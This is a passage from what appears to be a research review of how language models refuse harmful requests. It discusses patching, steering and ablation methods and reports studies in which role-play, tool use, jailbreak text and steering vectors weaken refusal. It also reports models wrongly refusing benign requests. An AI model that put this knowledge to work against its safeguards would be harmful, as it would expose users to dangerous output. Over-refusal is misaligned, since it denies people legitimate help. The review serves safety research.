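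Probes and projections can find information in hidden states that the model does not use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared chat requests with versions that the model could carry out through software tools. Refusal rates were lower for the tool versions in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Yet a harm direction estimated from the chat prompts still ranked harmful tool prompts above harmless ones 76% to 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The tool setting shifted the hidden states along that direction, but not disproportionately compared with randomly drawn directions. Information about harm could therefore still be read from the hidden states in cases where the models acted on harmful requests.

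A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, such as by detecting alarming vocabulary, though well-matched twin prompts make this less likely. Some probes also lose accuracy as a conversation proceeds, but that alone doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

Steering is evidence that a change in a model's hidden states causes a change in its answer, but the context may act through a different change. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the average change that a role-play scenario made to the hidden states at the decision position, then pushed the states in the opposite direction. When the prompts contained no persona, harmful answers fell on average in all four models. Refusals of the matching harmless prompts also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Although the vector came from the scenario's effect, pushing hard against it made the models more reluctant in general,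 which is different from undoing the scenario's effect on harmful requests.

A stricter test, as noted earlier, is to add back only what the context removed. Let $x_{\text{ctx}}$ and $x_{\text{none}}$ be the states recorded for one request with and without the context, at the same layer and position, and let $r$ be the direction under study. The edit

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{ctx}} + \big(r \cdot x_{\text{none}} - r \cdot x_{\text{ctx}}\big)\, r$$

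resets the projection onto $r$ to its no-context value and leaves the rest of the state alone. If refusal returns, the fall along $r$ was part of how the context worked. If copying the whole state restores refusal but this edit doesn't, the context probably works largely through other directions.

Ablation has a different weakness, which is that the size of the change is unknown. Setting a head's output to zero may give it a value it never takes in ordinary runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, comes with a warning about this. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measure the change on a scale where a component's value on the actual prompt is 1, its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Swapping in the matched prompt's value always gives −1, while setting the component to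 zero, or to its average over a dataset, gives a different position on the scale for each prompt. Two ablations that look equally thorough can therefore differ in strength, and patching from a matched prompt avoids this.

### A worked patching example

Patching takes three runs. The researcher first runs one prompt and saves the model's internal values, then runs a second prompt normally for comparison. In the third run, the researcher repeats the second prompt but replaces the values at one site with the saved ones, and the model computes everything after that site as usual.

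Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests without a context and 20% with it. The site is the hidden state at the decision position after a middle layer. Copying the no-context state into the runs with context raises refusal from 20% to 80%. The recovery fraction divides this gain by the whole gap between the two prompts:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{context}}}{p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{context}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20} = \frac{0.60}{0.75} = 0.8.$$

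A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the gap. Zhang and Nanda normalise their results the same way, but with a difference between token scores instead of a refusal rate. The fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the context lowered refusal only from 95% to 93%, one changed answer in a hundred would count as half the effect.

The researcher then reverses the patch, copying the with-context state into the runs without context. Refusal falls from 95% to only 80%, an effect of $0.15/0.75 = 0.2$. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. The restoring patch, which they call denoising, tests whether the no-context state is enough to bring refusal back, while the reverse patch, or noising, tests whether refusal depends on that state.

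Redundancy can produce exactly these figures. Call the patched site A, and suppose that a second site, B, can also support refusal. At B, for example, a later head might copy information straight from the request tokens, which the patch leaves alone. Of 100 requests, 75 change from refusal to an answer when the context is present. They might divide like this:

| What can support refusal | Requests | Restoring A with the context present | Replacing A without the context |
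|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 15 | Refusal returns | Refusal is lost |
| A or B, either being enough | 45 | Refusal returns | Refusal remains |
| B only | 15 | No refusal | Refusal remains |

Restoring A brings back $15 + 45 = 60$ refusals, while replacing A loses 15. Site B would give the same two results, so the recovery fractions of the two sites add up to 1.6 and can't be read as shares of a whole. Replacing A and B together should lower refusal to 20%, and that joint patch is the natural next experiment. If refusal instead needed both A and B, the asymmetry would be reversed, because restoring one site would bring back no refusals and replacing one would be enough to lose them.

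Real results show the same kind of asymmetry. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the outputs of three heads in one layer between prompts with and without a role-play scenario. Putting the no-scenario outputs into the scenario prompts lowered harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, while the reverse raised them by only 20.5. For three heads in another layer, linked to the task instructions after the request, the decrease was 29.5 points and the increase was 1.2. Each pair of patches uses the same two prompts, so dividing both effects by the gap between those prompts would not change their ratio.

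A yes-or-no outcome can also create this asymmetry, even without redundancy. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score for starting a refusal exceeds the score for starting an answer, and the difference between the scores is +3 without the context and −1 with it. If the patched site accounts for 2 of those 4 points, restoring it in the run with the context moves the difference from −1 to +1, and the model refuses. Replacing it in the run without the context moves the difference from +3 to +1, and the model still refuses. The site therefore has a recovery of 1 and a reverse effect of 0 when measured by refusals, but both are 0.5 when measured by the score difference. Measuring the score difference as well as the refusal rate separates the two explanations. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the score difference most among the common measures, but it covers only the first token of the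 response.

Removing a component may also change what other components do. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation replaced about 70% of what the removal took away. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar partial compensation across model sizes and families. A component can therefore matter even if ablating it has only a weak effect.

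Ahmad and colleagues dispute that any backup switches on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four chat models and found that 68 of 81 later components changed their contribution in proportion to the strength of the main signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal even in runs without any intervention. If the main signal contributes 5 and a later component contributes −2 in response, the total is 3. Removing the signal also removes the −2, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5, even without a backup. They chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the result may not hold elsewhere. None of these three studies concerned refusal. Whether or not backups switch on, though, ablating a component can understate its contribution.

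Replacing the hidden state at the decision position after the last layer with the one from the no-context run restores the first token's no-context probabilities exactly, whatever the mechanism was. High recovery at a late layer therefore gives little evidence of where the context acted. The layer at which recovery first rises is more informative, and patching single heads or MLPs can narrow the location further.

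### Errors and controls

Patching between prompts of different lengths goes wrong when the software matches tokens by their position from the start. The patching tool in *reward-lens* cuts the saved values to the target's length and copies them position by position, which works for prompts that begin with the same text. But if one prompt has 40 tokens of context before the request, its tenth token is part of the context, while the tenth token of the shorter prompt is part of the request. The patch would then overwrite values from the context with values from the request, and any resulting change in the answer could be mistaken for a real finding.

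Earlier context shifts the position of the request, so researchers can pair tokens across prompts by role rather than by position. Chowdhury and colleagues patched the template tokens that open the answer, which are the same in every prompt for a given model (four in Llama-3.1, three in Gemma-2). Researchers can also pair request tokens by their place within the request, after checking that the request was tokenized the same way in both prompts. Patching between the context prompt and a filler prompt of equal length avoids the mismatch in position, because the request then sits at the same position in both.

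Two quick tests catch programming mistakes. Copying a run's own values back into it should leave the answer unchanged. Patching the request position should also leave the answer unchanged when the two prompts differ only after the request, because the causal mask makes the hidden states at that position identical in both runs.

Prompt length alone can weaken refusal because added tokens take attention from the request, as the attention sum shows. The filler prompts measure this effect directly, and Arditi and colleagues used a random suffix in their experiment for the same purpose.

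*Changed system messages* are easier to overlook. In the first set of comparisons by Chowdhury and colleagues, the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a one-sentence system message and the role-play prompts did not. Those comparisons therefore changed two things at once, and the system message comes early enough to affect every later hidden state. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed a similar internal pattern, which is reassuring for that model. The researchers' later experiments kept the system message the same.

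Researchers often keep only the requests that a model refuses without the context, since only those refusals can disappear. This selection can make a context seem to reduce refusals when it has no effect. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 borderline requests 70% of the time. A researcher keeps the 70 that it refused in one run, then runs them again with a context that does nothing. The model refuses about 49 of them, so the refusal rate seems to drop from 100% to 70%. Always choosing the most probable token makes repeated runs agree, but a trivial change of wording can still change whether the model refuses a borderline request. Running the filler prompts on the same selected requests reveals this false drop. Reporting results for all requests also helps, since a sample of refused requests can't show a context causing new refusals.

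Selection can also leave very small groups. Chowdhury and colleagues compared requests whose refusal disappeared under role-play with requests whose refusal survived. For one role-play template in Llama, the refusal disappeared for 453 requests and survived for 4. The difference between the groups persisted when they repeated the comparison using only templates with at least 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals and measured both groups against a common reference built from separate requests.

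How a study recognises a refusal matters as much as how it chooses its requests. *Keyword matching* counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it can miscount an apology followed by full instructions and miss a refusal in unusual words. The alternative is a judge, usually another language model, that labels what the answer provides. Judges also make mistakes, and comparing a sample of their labels with human labels would show how many. Chowdhury and colleagues had no such sample, so they calculated how many labels would have to be wrong to erase each result: at least 145 out of 516 for the 56.2-point fall, but three for the 1.2-point rise. A study should also use the same criterion in every condition. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for executed tool calls in one setting and used a judge model in the other, and they acknowledge that this difference, along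 with differences in wording, may explain part of the gap they found. They averaged over three versions of each instruction to reduce the influence of wording.

A two-way label also miscounts *broken text*, because an answer that repeats itself or makes no sense isn't a refusal and so counts as compliance. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, gave such text its own label, which applied to more than half of Llama's outputs under persona steering. Unedited runs need this label too, since Chowdhury and colleagues flagged 57.4% of Llama's answers to harmless twins in one role-play format as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before any intervention. Score differences have a related flaw. The run with context usually gives the start of an answer a high score, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that score and look like a partial return of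 refusal. Checking the two scores separately shows which one changed.

Finally, researchers need to compare an intervention with an arbitrary one of the same size. For a direction, the usual control is a random direction at the same layer. Zhong and Li's steering lowered refusal in Llama from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction two layers later brought refusal back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at the steered layer itself brought refusal back to 96.8%, but that mostly just reverses the steering. Removing a random direction is a weak control because a hidden state normally extends only slightly along it, so the removal changes very little. A fairer control would shift the state in a random direction by as much as the real intervention shifts it.

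For heads, the control is a random group with the same number of heads in the same layer. Chowdhury and colleagues drew three such groups for each selected group, and the random groups containing none of the selected heads did not reproduce the large reductions in harmful answers. One random group included a selected head, so they reported it separately. Random groups matched this way may still contain heads that contribute much less than the selected ones. Rodríguez and colleagues, who studied individual MLP units, matched the random set by layer and by the overall size of each unit's contribution. This guards against the possibility that removing any set of strong contributors would have had the same effect.

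## The attention heads and feed-forward layers involved

In a transformer, only attention can bring information about a request to the decision position, so refusing a particular request depends on attention. A head might push the hidden state there towards refusal directly, or it might deliver a signal of harm that a later MLP turns into refusal. Earlier context could change what the heads deliver or how later layers process it.

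### From attention to MLPs

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, argue that attention mainly delivers the signal that a request is harmful and that MLPs mainly turn it into refusal. They studied 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each in base and chat versions, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every layer, they separately recorded the vectors that attention and the MLP add to the residual stream.

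In all 36 versions, probes separated harmful from harmless prompts better with the attention vectors than with the MLP vectors, averaged over layers. The advantage was largest in early layers. The MLP vectors also contained information about harm, but adding them to the residual stream did not make the two groups easier to separate, perhaps because the stream already contained it.

To measure the push towards refusal, Weng and colleagues took the hidden state $x$ before and after each addition and applied the model's final output step to it, as if the network ended there. This gives a score $z_w(x)$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. If $R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $C$ a set typical of helpful answers, the refusal score is

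$$E(x) = \log \sum_{w \in R} e^{z_w(x)} - \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{z_w(x)}.$$

A component's contribution is the average change in $E$ when its output is added on harmful prompts, minus the same average on harmless ones. A component that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal therefore scores zero. Summed over layers, the MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 chat models. Chat training raised the MLP total in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, but the probes did not systematically improve. Base models apparently already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the main thing they lack is the step from that distinction to refusal.

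The evidence that this step happens in late layers is weaker. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in the base models and 64% in the chat models, but only the chat models had received a chat template. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions the same plain text in six pairs, the MLP total was still higher in the chat model in all six, but the late share was higher in only two. The score $E$ is also biased toward late layers, because an early component may write something that becomes a refusal word only after further processing, and $E$ does not count that contribution.

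### Cutting the path

Those measurements don't show that the MLPs respond to attention's output. To test this, Weng and colleagues patched attention vectors at the decision position between matched harmful and benign prompts, which shifted the final refusal score. They then repeated the patch while resetting a group of later MLPs to their outputs from the unpatched run. Any part of the shift that disappears depended on those MLPs changing. For comparison, they also reset an equal number of randomly chosen later MLPs.

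| Model | Patch | Shift removed by selected MLPs | Shift removed by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful into benign | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful into benign | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Benign into harmful | 69.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmful into benign | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma4-12B | Benign into harmful | 86.6% | 84.4% |

Resetting random groups of MLPs also removed much of the shift, especially in Gemma, so the conversion seems to be spread over many MLPs, though some of the random groups may have overlapped with the selected ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the selected MLPs removed only 19% and 11% of the shift, so most of the effect there came through some other path.

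Weng and colleagues also tried resetting attention instead of the MLPs at the same later layers. They chose the layers using half of the prompts and tested on the other half. Resetting the MLPs removed 26.5% of the shift in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma. Resetting attention removed 19.2% in Gemma and made the shift larger in Llama and Qwen3. This is good evidence that the later MLPs matter more than later attention. Llama's MLP figure had been 64.4% with a different set of layers, so the size of the effect can depend heavily on which layers are chosen.

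The patches also changed how the models answered. Qwen3-8B refused 11 of 100 benign requests normally, 39 with attention vectors from harmful prompts, and 14 when the MLPs were also reset to their normal outputs. The reset reversed 25 of the 28 added refusals but only about two-thirds of the shift in score, which can happen because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. The opposite patch had less effect on behaviour. With attention vectors from benign prompts, Gemma answered 22 of 100 harmful requests instead of 4, and Llama answered 10 instead of 8. Copying the attention vectors at those layers evidently does not replace everything that supports a refusal.

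### Detection heads and refusal heads

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) divided attention heads by role. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. A *detection head* attends from the last input token to that word much more strongly when the word is the harmful one. A *refusal head* writes along a refusal direction while the model generates its response. They also identified "safety neurons", MLP units that write along the same direction.

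Refusal heads are defined by what they write, but detection heads are defined only by where they attend, so a detection head can contribute nothing to refusal. Because the prompts differ by only one word, the test also can't fully distinguish a head that responds to harm from one that responds to alarming words.

Chu and colleagues then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the paired prompts and measured the refusal heads' contribution. In five of six models, inserting the outputs from the harmless prompt into the harmful run removed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference in that contribution. The reverse swap produced 39.4% to 70.6% of the difference. The refusal heads therefore depend partly on the detection heads. Removing the detection signal had a weaker effect than adding it, as would be expected if the refusal heads also draw on other sources.

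Llama-3-8B was the exception, with effects of 0.7% and 18.2%. Yet doubling the output of its detection heads raised the share of safe responses under a suffix attack from 72% to 97%, so these heads can influence the answer, though apparently not mainly through the refusal heads that Chu and colleagues identified. The percentages are also less reliable for this model because its harmful and harmless runs differed less. Amplification may simply make a model more likely to refuse in general. When Chu and colleagues made the most effective amplifications permanent, refusals of harmless borderline requests rose in five of the six models.

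Zeroing the safety neurons lowered the refusal heads' contribution even more than zeroing the detection heads did, which is consistent with Weng and colleagues' view that MLPs are important. The two accounts differ on the last step, which Chu and colleagues attribute to attention heads. The timing of the measurements may explain this difference. Weng and colleagues measured just before the first word of the answer, whereas Chu and colleagues averaged over the whole response, during which heads can also attend to refusal words the model has already written.

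### Why removing a head may change nothing

In a hypothetical model, three heads each contribute 3 towards refusal, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 4. Removing any one head leaves a total of 6, so the model still refuses, and a researcher who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. But refusal depends on their combined contribution, so if a context lowers each head's contribution to 1, the total falls to 3 and the model answers.

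These three heads are redundant, because all of them contribute in ordinary runs. A backup head would contribute little until another head failed. Measuring the remaining heads' contributions after removing one head can distinguish the two cases, since redundant heads' contributions would stay at 3 and a backup head's would rise. The studies of compensation described earlier do not settle whether refusal has backup heads. The patching results of Weng and colleagues and of Chu and colleagues are reasonably consistent with ordinary redundancy alone.

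Removing a head also doesn't show how context has changed it. If a head's contribution falls to zero when context is present, the head may now attend only to tokens from which it copies nothing relevant to refusal, or it may still receive 1.5 from the request while the context contributes −1.5. Setting the head's output to zero changes nothing along the refusal direction in either case. In the second case, blocking its attention to the context would restore a contribution of at least 1.5, and more if the freed attention returned to the request. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring each token's contribution, not just the head's total.

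### Which signals survive adversarial text

Yin and colleagues measured this for adversarial prompts in the token-by-token analysis described earlier. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attack version. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B, so the results describe the rare attacks that worked on these models.

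Among the attention heads that responded differently to harmful and benign requests, Yin and colleagues call those that contributed less to refusal under attack "adversarially compromised" and those that contributed more "safety-aligned". Llama-3 had 21 compromised heads and 17 safety-aligned heads, and Llama-2 had 20 and 19. The compromised heads were mostly in early layers and the safety-aligned heads mostly in middle layers. Larger groups of heads, 80 in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2, changed little under attack.

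When Yin and colleagues pushed the compromised heads' outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2. The same push on random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%. They call this an ablation, but they subtract a fixed amount from the heads' output instead of removing it, which can drive a head's contribution well below zero. The experiment shows that a strong push against refusal in a few heads is enough to change the answer. Removing those heads' output might have much less effect. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that real attacks may work in other ways too.

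The evidence for persistent harm signals is harder to interpret. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads in the same way during attacks reduced the average size of later heads' activity along the refusal direction by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. However, the attacks alone had already reduced it by 44% and 28% compared with plain harmful requests. The average also ignores sign, so a push away from refusal counts as much as a push towards it.

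The activity that remains also may not be knowledge that the request is harmful. The safety-aligned heads' strong response came from the attack text, so they may be reacting to that text itself. A good control would put a benign request inside the same text. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried this with their own harm detectors in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. When trained only on plain prompts, the detectors for two transformers flagged every benign prompt inside a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the training data corrected the error. A harm signal that persists in adversarial text is therefore convincing only if it stays low for benign requests in the same text.

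Weng and colleagues compared attacks in three models by their harm scores in attention and their MLP contributions. Attacks that disguise a request inside another task had the lowest harm scores, fairly low MLP contributions and the highest success rate. Two other families of attack had higher harm scores but still weak MLP contributions. Optimised suffixes left the MLP contributions close to those for plain harmful requests, and these attacks succeeded less often. So adversarial text can apparently weaken the model's recognition of harm, or leave much of that recognition in place and weaken its conversion into refusal. A low harm score may also mean that the probe works poorly on unfamiliar text, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness scores on a new dataset.

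Weng and colleagues then used the two measurements, an attention score and an MLP score, to choose which reminder, if any, to add after each request: one about safety, one about helpfulness, or one about both. Across eight models, the average of three error rates (harmful answers to attacks and two kinds of false refusal) was 30.3% when the choice used both scores, 38.1% with the attention score alone, and 35.0% with the MLP score alone, so the two scores contain different information. But even the helpfulness reminder, when added to every request, cut harmful answers to attacks from 96.0% to 68.2%. The researchers had chosen attack prompts that had worked before, and almost any change to the text could make some of those fail, so part of every reminder's apparent benefit may come from this selection.

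These lists of heads are all probably incomplete. Other work has found heads tied to role-play scenarios, heads that suppress refusal after reasoning, and heads that select an answer letter. A search using plain harmful requests could easily miss them.

### Refusal without attention

Some language models carry earlier text forward without attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses a *selective scan*, in which each layer keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it at every token. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $m_t$ the running state and $y_t$ the output, the update is

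$$m_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, m_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, m_t + D\, x_t.$$

The model computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, while $A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls how much of the old state the model keeps and how much of the new token it adds.

Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether such a model has the same kind of refusal direction as a transformer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of internal vectors. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, which limits the fitting's ability to create a false match. They then used the rotation to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's space and removed the mapped direction from Falcon-Mamba. They repeated the test on RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of recurrence, and on Zamba2, a hybrid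 of scan and attention layers.

| Model and site | Harmful answers, unmodified | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, scan output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrence output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, scan output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing Llama's. The RWKV-6 result is less clear because removing a random direction also did a lot of damage. In Zamba2, the scan output mattered much more than the attention output, but this may be partly because the model has only a few attention layers, placed at intervals.

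A usable refusal direction therefore doesn't require attention. In a transformer, the request influences that direction through attention, but attention alone doesn't produce it. Bosco and Srinivasan found that directions estimated from a transformer's MLP outputs worked as well as those from its attention outputs, which supports this.

Context might interfere differently in these models. A selective scan has no attention weights that must add up to 1, so it has no exact counterpart to diverted attention. Later text could still weaken the trace of a request, because each update can shrink the old running state. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test this, and their experiments focus more on the direction than on how context reaches it. They found that a probe could detect harm from the step size $\Delta_t$ almost as well as from the scan's output, but holding $\Delta_t$ constant did not change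 refusal.

Bosco and Srinivasan also report that adding directions estimated from the residual stream usually produced broken text, and they recommend estimating directions from the output a layer adds to the stream instead. This is hard to reconcile with earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who obtained working directions from the residual stream in 13 transformers. Steering strength may explain part of the discrepancy, since Bosco and Srinivasan found that the residual-stream directions could work within a narrow range of low strengths.

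### Tracing the features behind one refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using units finer than whole heads and MLPs. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the MLPs with more interpretable features and traces how those features lead to a chosen output token, producing an *attribution graph*. Because the method replaces only the MLPs, the graph does little to explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another.

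In the original study, Haiku's refusal of a direct request about bombs depended on features for *making* a bomb, and recognising the topic alone was not enough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) adds a preliminary analysis of Haiku refusing a request written in an unusual form. Features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which promoted the first word of the reply. The verb contributed very little. The researchers therefore changed the verb to make the question a harmless one about detecting a bomb. Haiku still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. When the same question was worded ordinarily, Haiku answered it.

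When the researchers suppressed the refusal features partway through that reply, the model's next words correctly named bomb detection as the topic. The refusal already under way therefore seems to have caused the false description of the request, which fits Son and colleagues' proposal that a model settles on refusing before it specifies the reason.

The graph did not show why the unusual form caused a refusal. The main bomb feature was more active on an ordinary question that Haiku answered, so that feature can't be the whole cause. Tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error terms, which represent computation that the interpretable features don't capture. Anthropic speculates that the form resembled attacks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but found no feature that directly supports this.

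## Who is asking and who is answering

Describing the person making a request, or giving the assistant a character, can affect refusal even when the request itself stays the same. However, many of the experiments on hidden states use a steering vector instead of such text, and their results may not hold when a user mentions a job or a bad day.

### Descriptions of the user

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how Llama 2 13B treats different kinds of user. Llama refused the original harmful requests, so the researchers had another model reword them to be less blatant, and set aside 100 of the reworded requests for testing. About a tenth no longer had a harmful aim after rewording. When the prompt didn't describe the user, Llama answered or began to answer 39% of the requests.

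The researchers then changed the apparent user in two ways. In the text condition, they put about 100 first-person statements about the user's character before the request. In the steering condition, they turned the statements into yes-or-no questions and averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two answers. They then added the resulting vector to the prompt's hidden states at layer 13 of 40, or subtracted it from them.

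| Kind of user | Answered, with text | Answered, vector added | Answered, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Law-abiding | 35% | 38% | 34% |
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Power-seeking | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42% | 45% | 40% |

In the text condition, unflattering descriptions of the user made Llama answer less often, and describing the user as unlawful lowered the rate most. Among the flattering descriptions, only curiosity raised the rate significantly. The coffee drinker description is a filler control, and its 42% answer rate suggests that a long preamble alone does not cause the drop.

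Steering by subtracting the selfish vector raised the share of requests answered to 53%, more than any text did. The unlawful vector lowered it much less than the unlawful text did. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that steering towards well-meaning users makes the model more willing to answer, but at layer 13 the altruistic vector gave 38% whether they added or subtracted it. The coffee vector, which should be irrelevant, gave 45% when added. With only 100 requests, differences of that size are weak evidence.

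Text and steering also differed on the roughly ten harmless requests. The text tended to cause refusals of those too, while steering mostly affected the harmful ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model treats people's claims of good character as a reason for suspicion. With so few requests, this explanation is only a guess, but the difference is one more sign that the vector does not reproduce the text's effect.

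The vectors for unflattering users pointed in much the same direction as a vector for refusal, with cosine similarities at layer 13 of 0.88 for the selfish user and 0.74 for the unlawful one. Part of this overlap comes from the method, because vectors built from questions with the answer "yes" resembled one another whatever their subject. Subtracting the refusal vector raised the response rate only to 42%, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues take as a sign that changing the user's apparent character works better than suppressing refusal directly. A simpler explanation is that their refusal vector was poor, since the direction that Arditi and colleagues derived from harmful and harmless requests had a far larger effect in a smaller Llama 2 model.

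The results also depend on uncertain labels and come mostly from one model. When people rated a sample of responses as harmful or safe, their agreement was 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including the automatic judge lowered it to 0.378. A preliminary test on Gemma 7B counted a request as answered if steering at any layer produced an answer. In that test, the selfish vector made almost no difference (59% of requests were answered when it was added and 61% when it was subtracted), while the coffee vector made a difference of 20 points.

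More recent evidence on text comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) placed a short biography before each of 176 tasks, which came in harmful and benign versions. The biography mentioned an ordinary office job and a few hobbies, and in one variant it ended with a sentence disclosing a mental health condition.

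The bland biography generally increased refusals and lowered scores on harmful tasks, and adding the disclosure often moved both a little further. Scores on benign tasks fell too. GPT-5.2's score fell from 62.3% without a biography to 55.7% with one and 51.9% with the disclosure added. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 59.5% to 50.7% and 44.6%. In both models, the bland biography accounted for more than half of the total drop. The effects were modest, and some were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Yildirim also did not test an extra sentence that disclosed something neutral, so part of the further drop may come from adding any personal detail.

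In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured hidden states, which Yildirim did not, but they studied the user's expertise rather than refusal. In two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B, they computed an expertise direction as the difference in mean hidden states between statements by experts and by novices. They then asked the models work-related questions from 20 professions, each followed by a sentence giving the user's job. In nearly every profession, a relevant job produced a higher projection onto the expertise direction than an unrelated one. Steering along this direction made answers more or less technical and changed the models' decisions in a separate hiring task.

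So ordinary text about a user can move hidden states along a direction that affects behaviour, but the move doesn't always affect the answer. Fuentes and Mueller found cases where demographic details changed the expertise projection while the reading level of the answers stayed about the same. Their prompts also put the user's details after the question, so the details could not alter the question's hidden states. In Yildirim's prompts, the biographies came before the task.

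### Early decoding and Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked for the point in Llama's network where a refusal becomes fixed. They used early decoding, which takes the hidden state at the last prompt position from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers and converts it directly into the first token of the response. The model then generated the rest normally. They counted a request as answered if decoding from any tested layer after layer 13 produced an answer. By this measure, Llama answered 55% of requests, compared with 39% in ordinary runs.

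They conclude that harmful information often remains in earlier layers even when the model refuses, but the figures support a weaker claim. Counting success at any layer gives each request many chances, and the best single layer reached only 40%, about the same as no intervention. Early decoding also changes only the first token, and the full network generates the rest. An answer obtained this way shows that the model could produce the content once the usual opening was removed, much as the imposed openings did in Olmo, but not that the content was already present in the early state.

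Different layers unlocked different requests, so the combined figure is higher than the best figure for any single layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues infer that safeguards at different depths handle different attacks. Some variation like this would also appear if skipping layers changed the first token more or less at random.

The researchers also tested whether the kind of user changes how the model interprets the request. They used *Patchscopes*, a method that copies a hidden state from one prompt into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. The first prompt was a harmful request, with the selfish vector added or subtracted at layer 13. The researchers copied the hidden state of its last token into placeholder positions in the second prompt, which was about the request's nature or the user's motive.

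With the selfish vector subtracted, the descriptions became charitable. For a request about selling products that resemble well-known brands, the model wrote that the user wanted to avoid plagiarism and respect other people's rights. To put a number on the effect, the researchers compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word about the user's motives:

$$\frac{p'_{\text{good}} - p'_{\text{bad}}}{p'_{\text{good}} + p'_{\text{bad}}} - \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}},$$

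where the primed probabilities come from the steered state and the others from the unsteered one. The score was higher when they subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it.

This is weaker evidence of a changed reading than it appears. The researchers added the vector at layer 13 and copied the state from the same layer, so no layer had yet processed the request together with the vector. The copied state was the ordinary state plus or minus a fixed vector, and the model may have been describing that vector. A test with an unfinished sentence that contained no request supports this suspicion. Adding the selfish vector again led to descriptions of people after money or personal data, and subtracting it led to descriptions of people who ask for consent.

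Patchscopes could test persona text directly. A researcher could copy the state at the last request token, with and without a description of the user before the request, and compare what the model writes about each state. This would avoid any effect from an injected vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared steered states with unsteered ones but reported no test with persona text.

### A character for the assistant

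Context can also describe the assistant. Zhong and Li studied what they call a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 313 harmful prompts. They added a persona vector to the hidden states at layer 20 and then removed the component along the persona direction at various layers.

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
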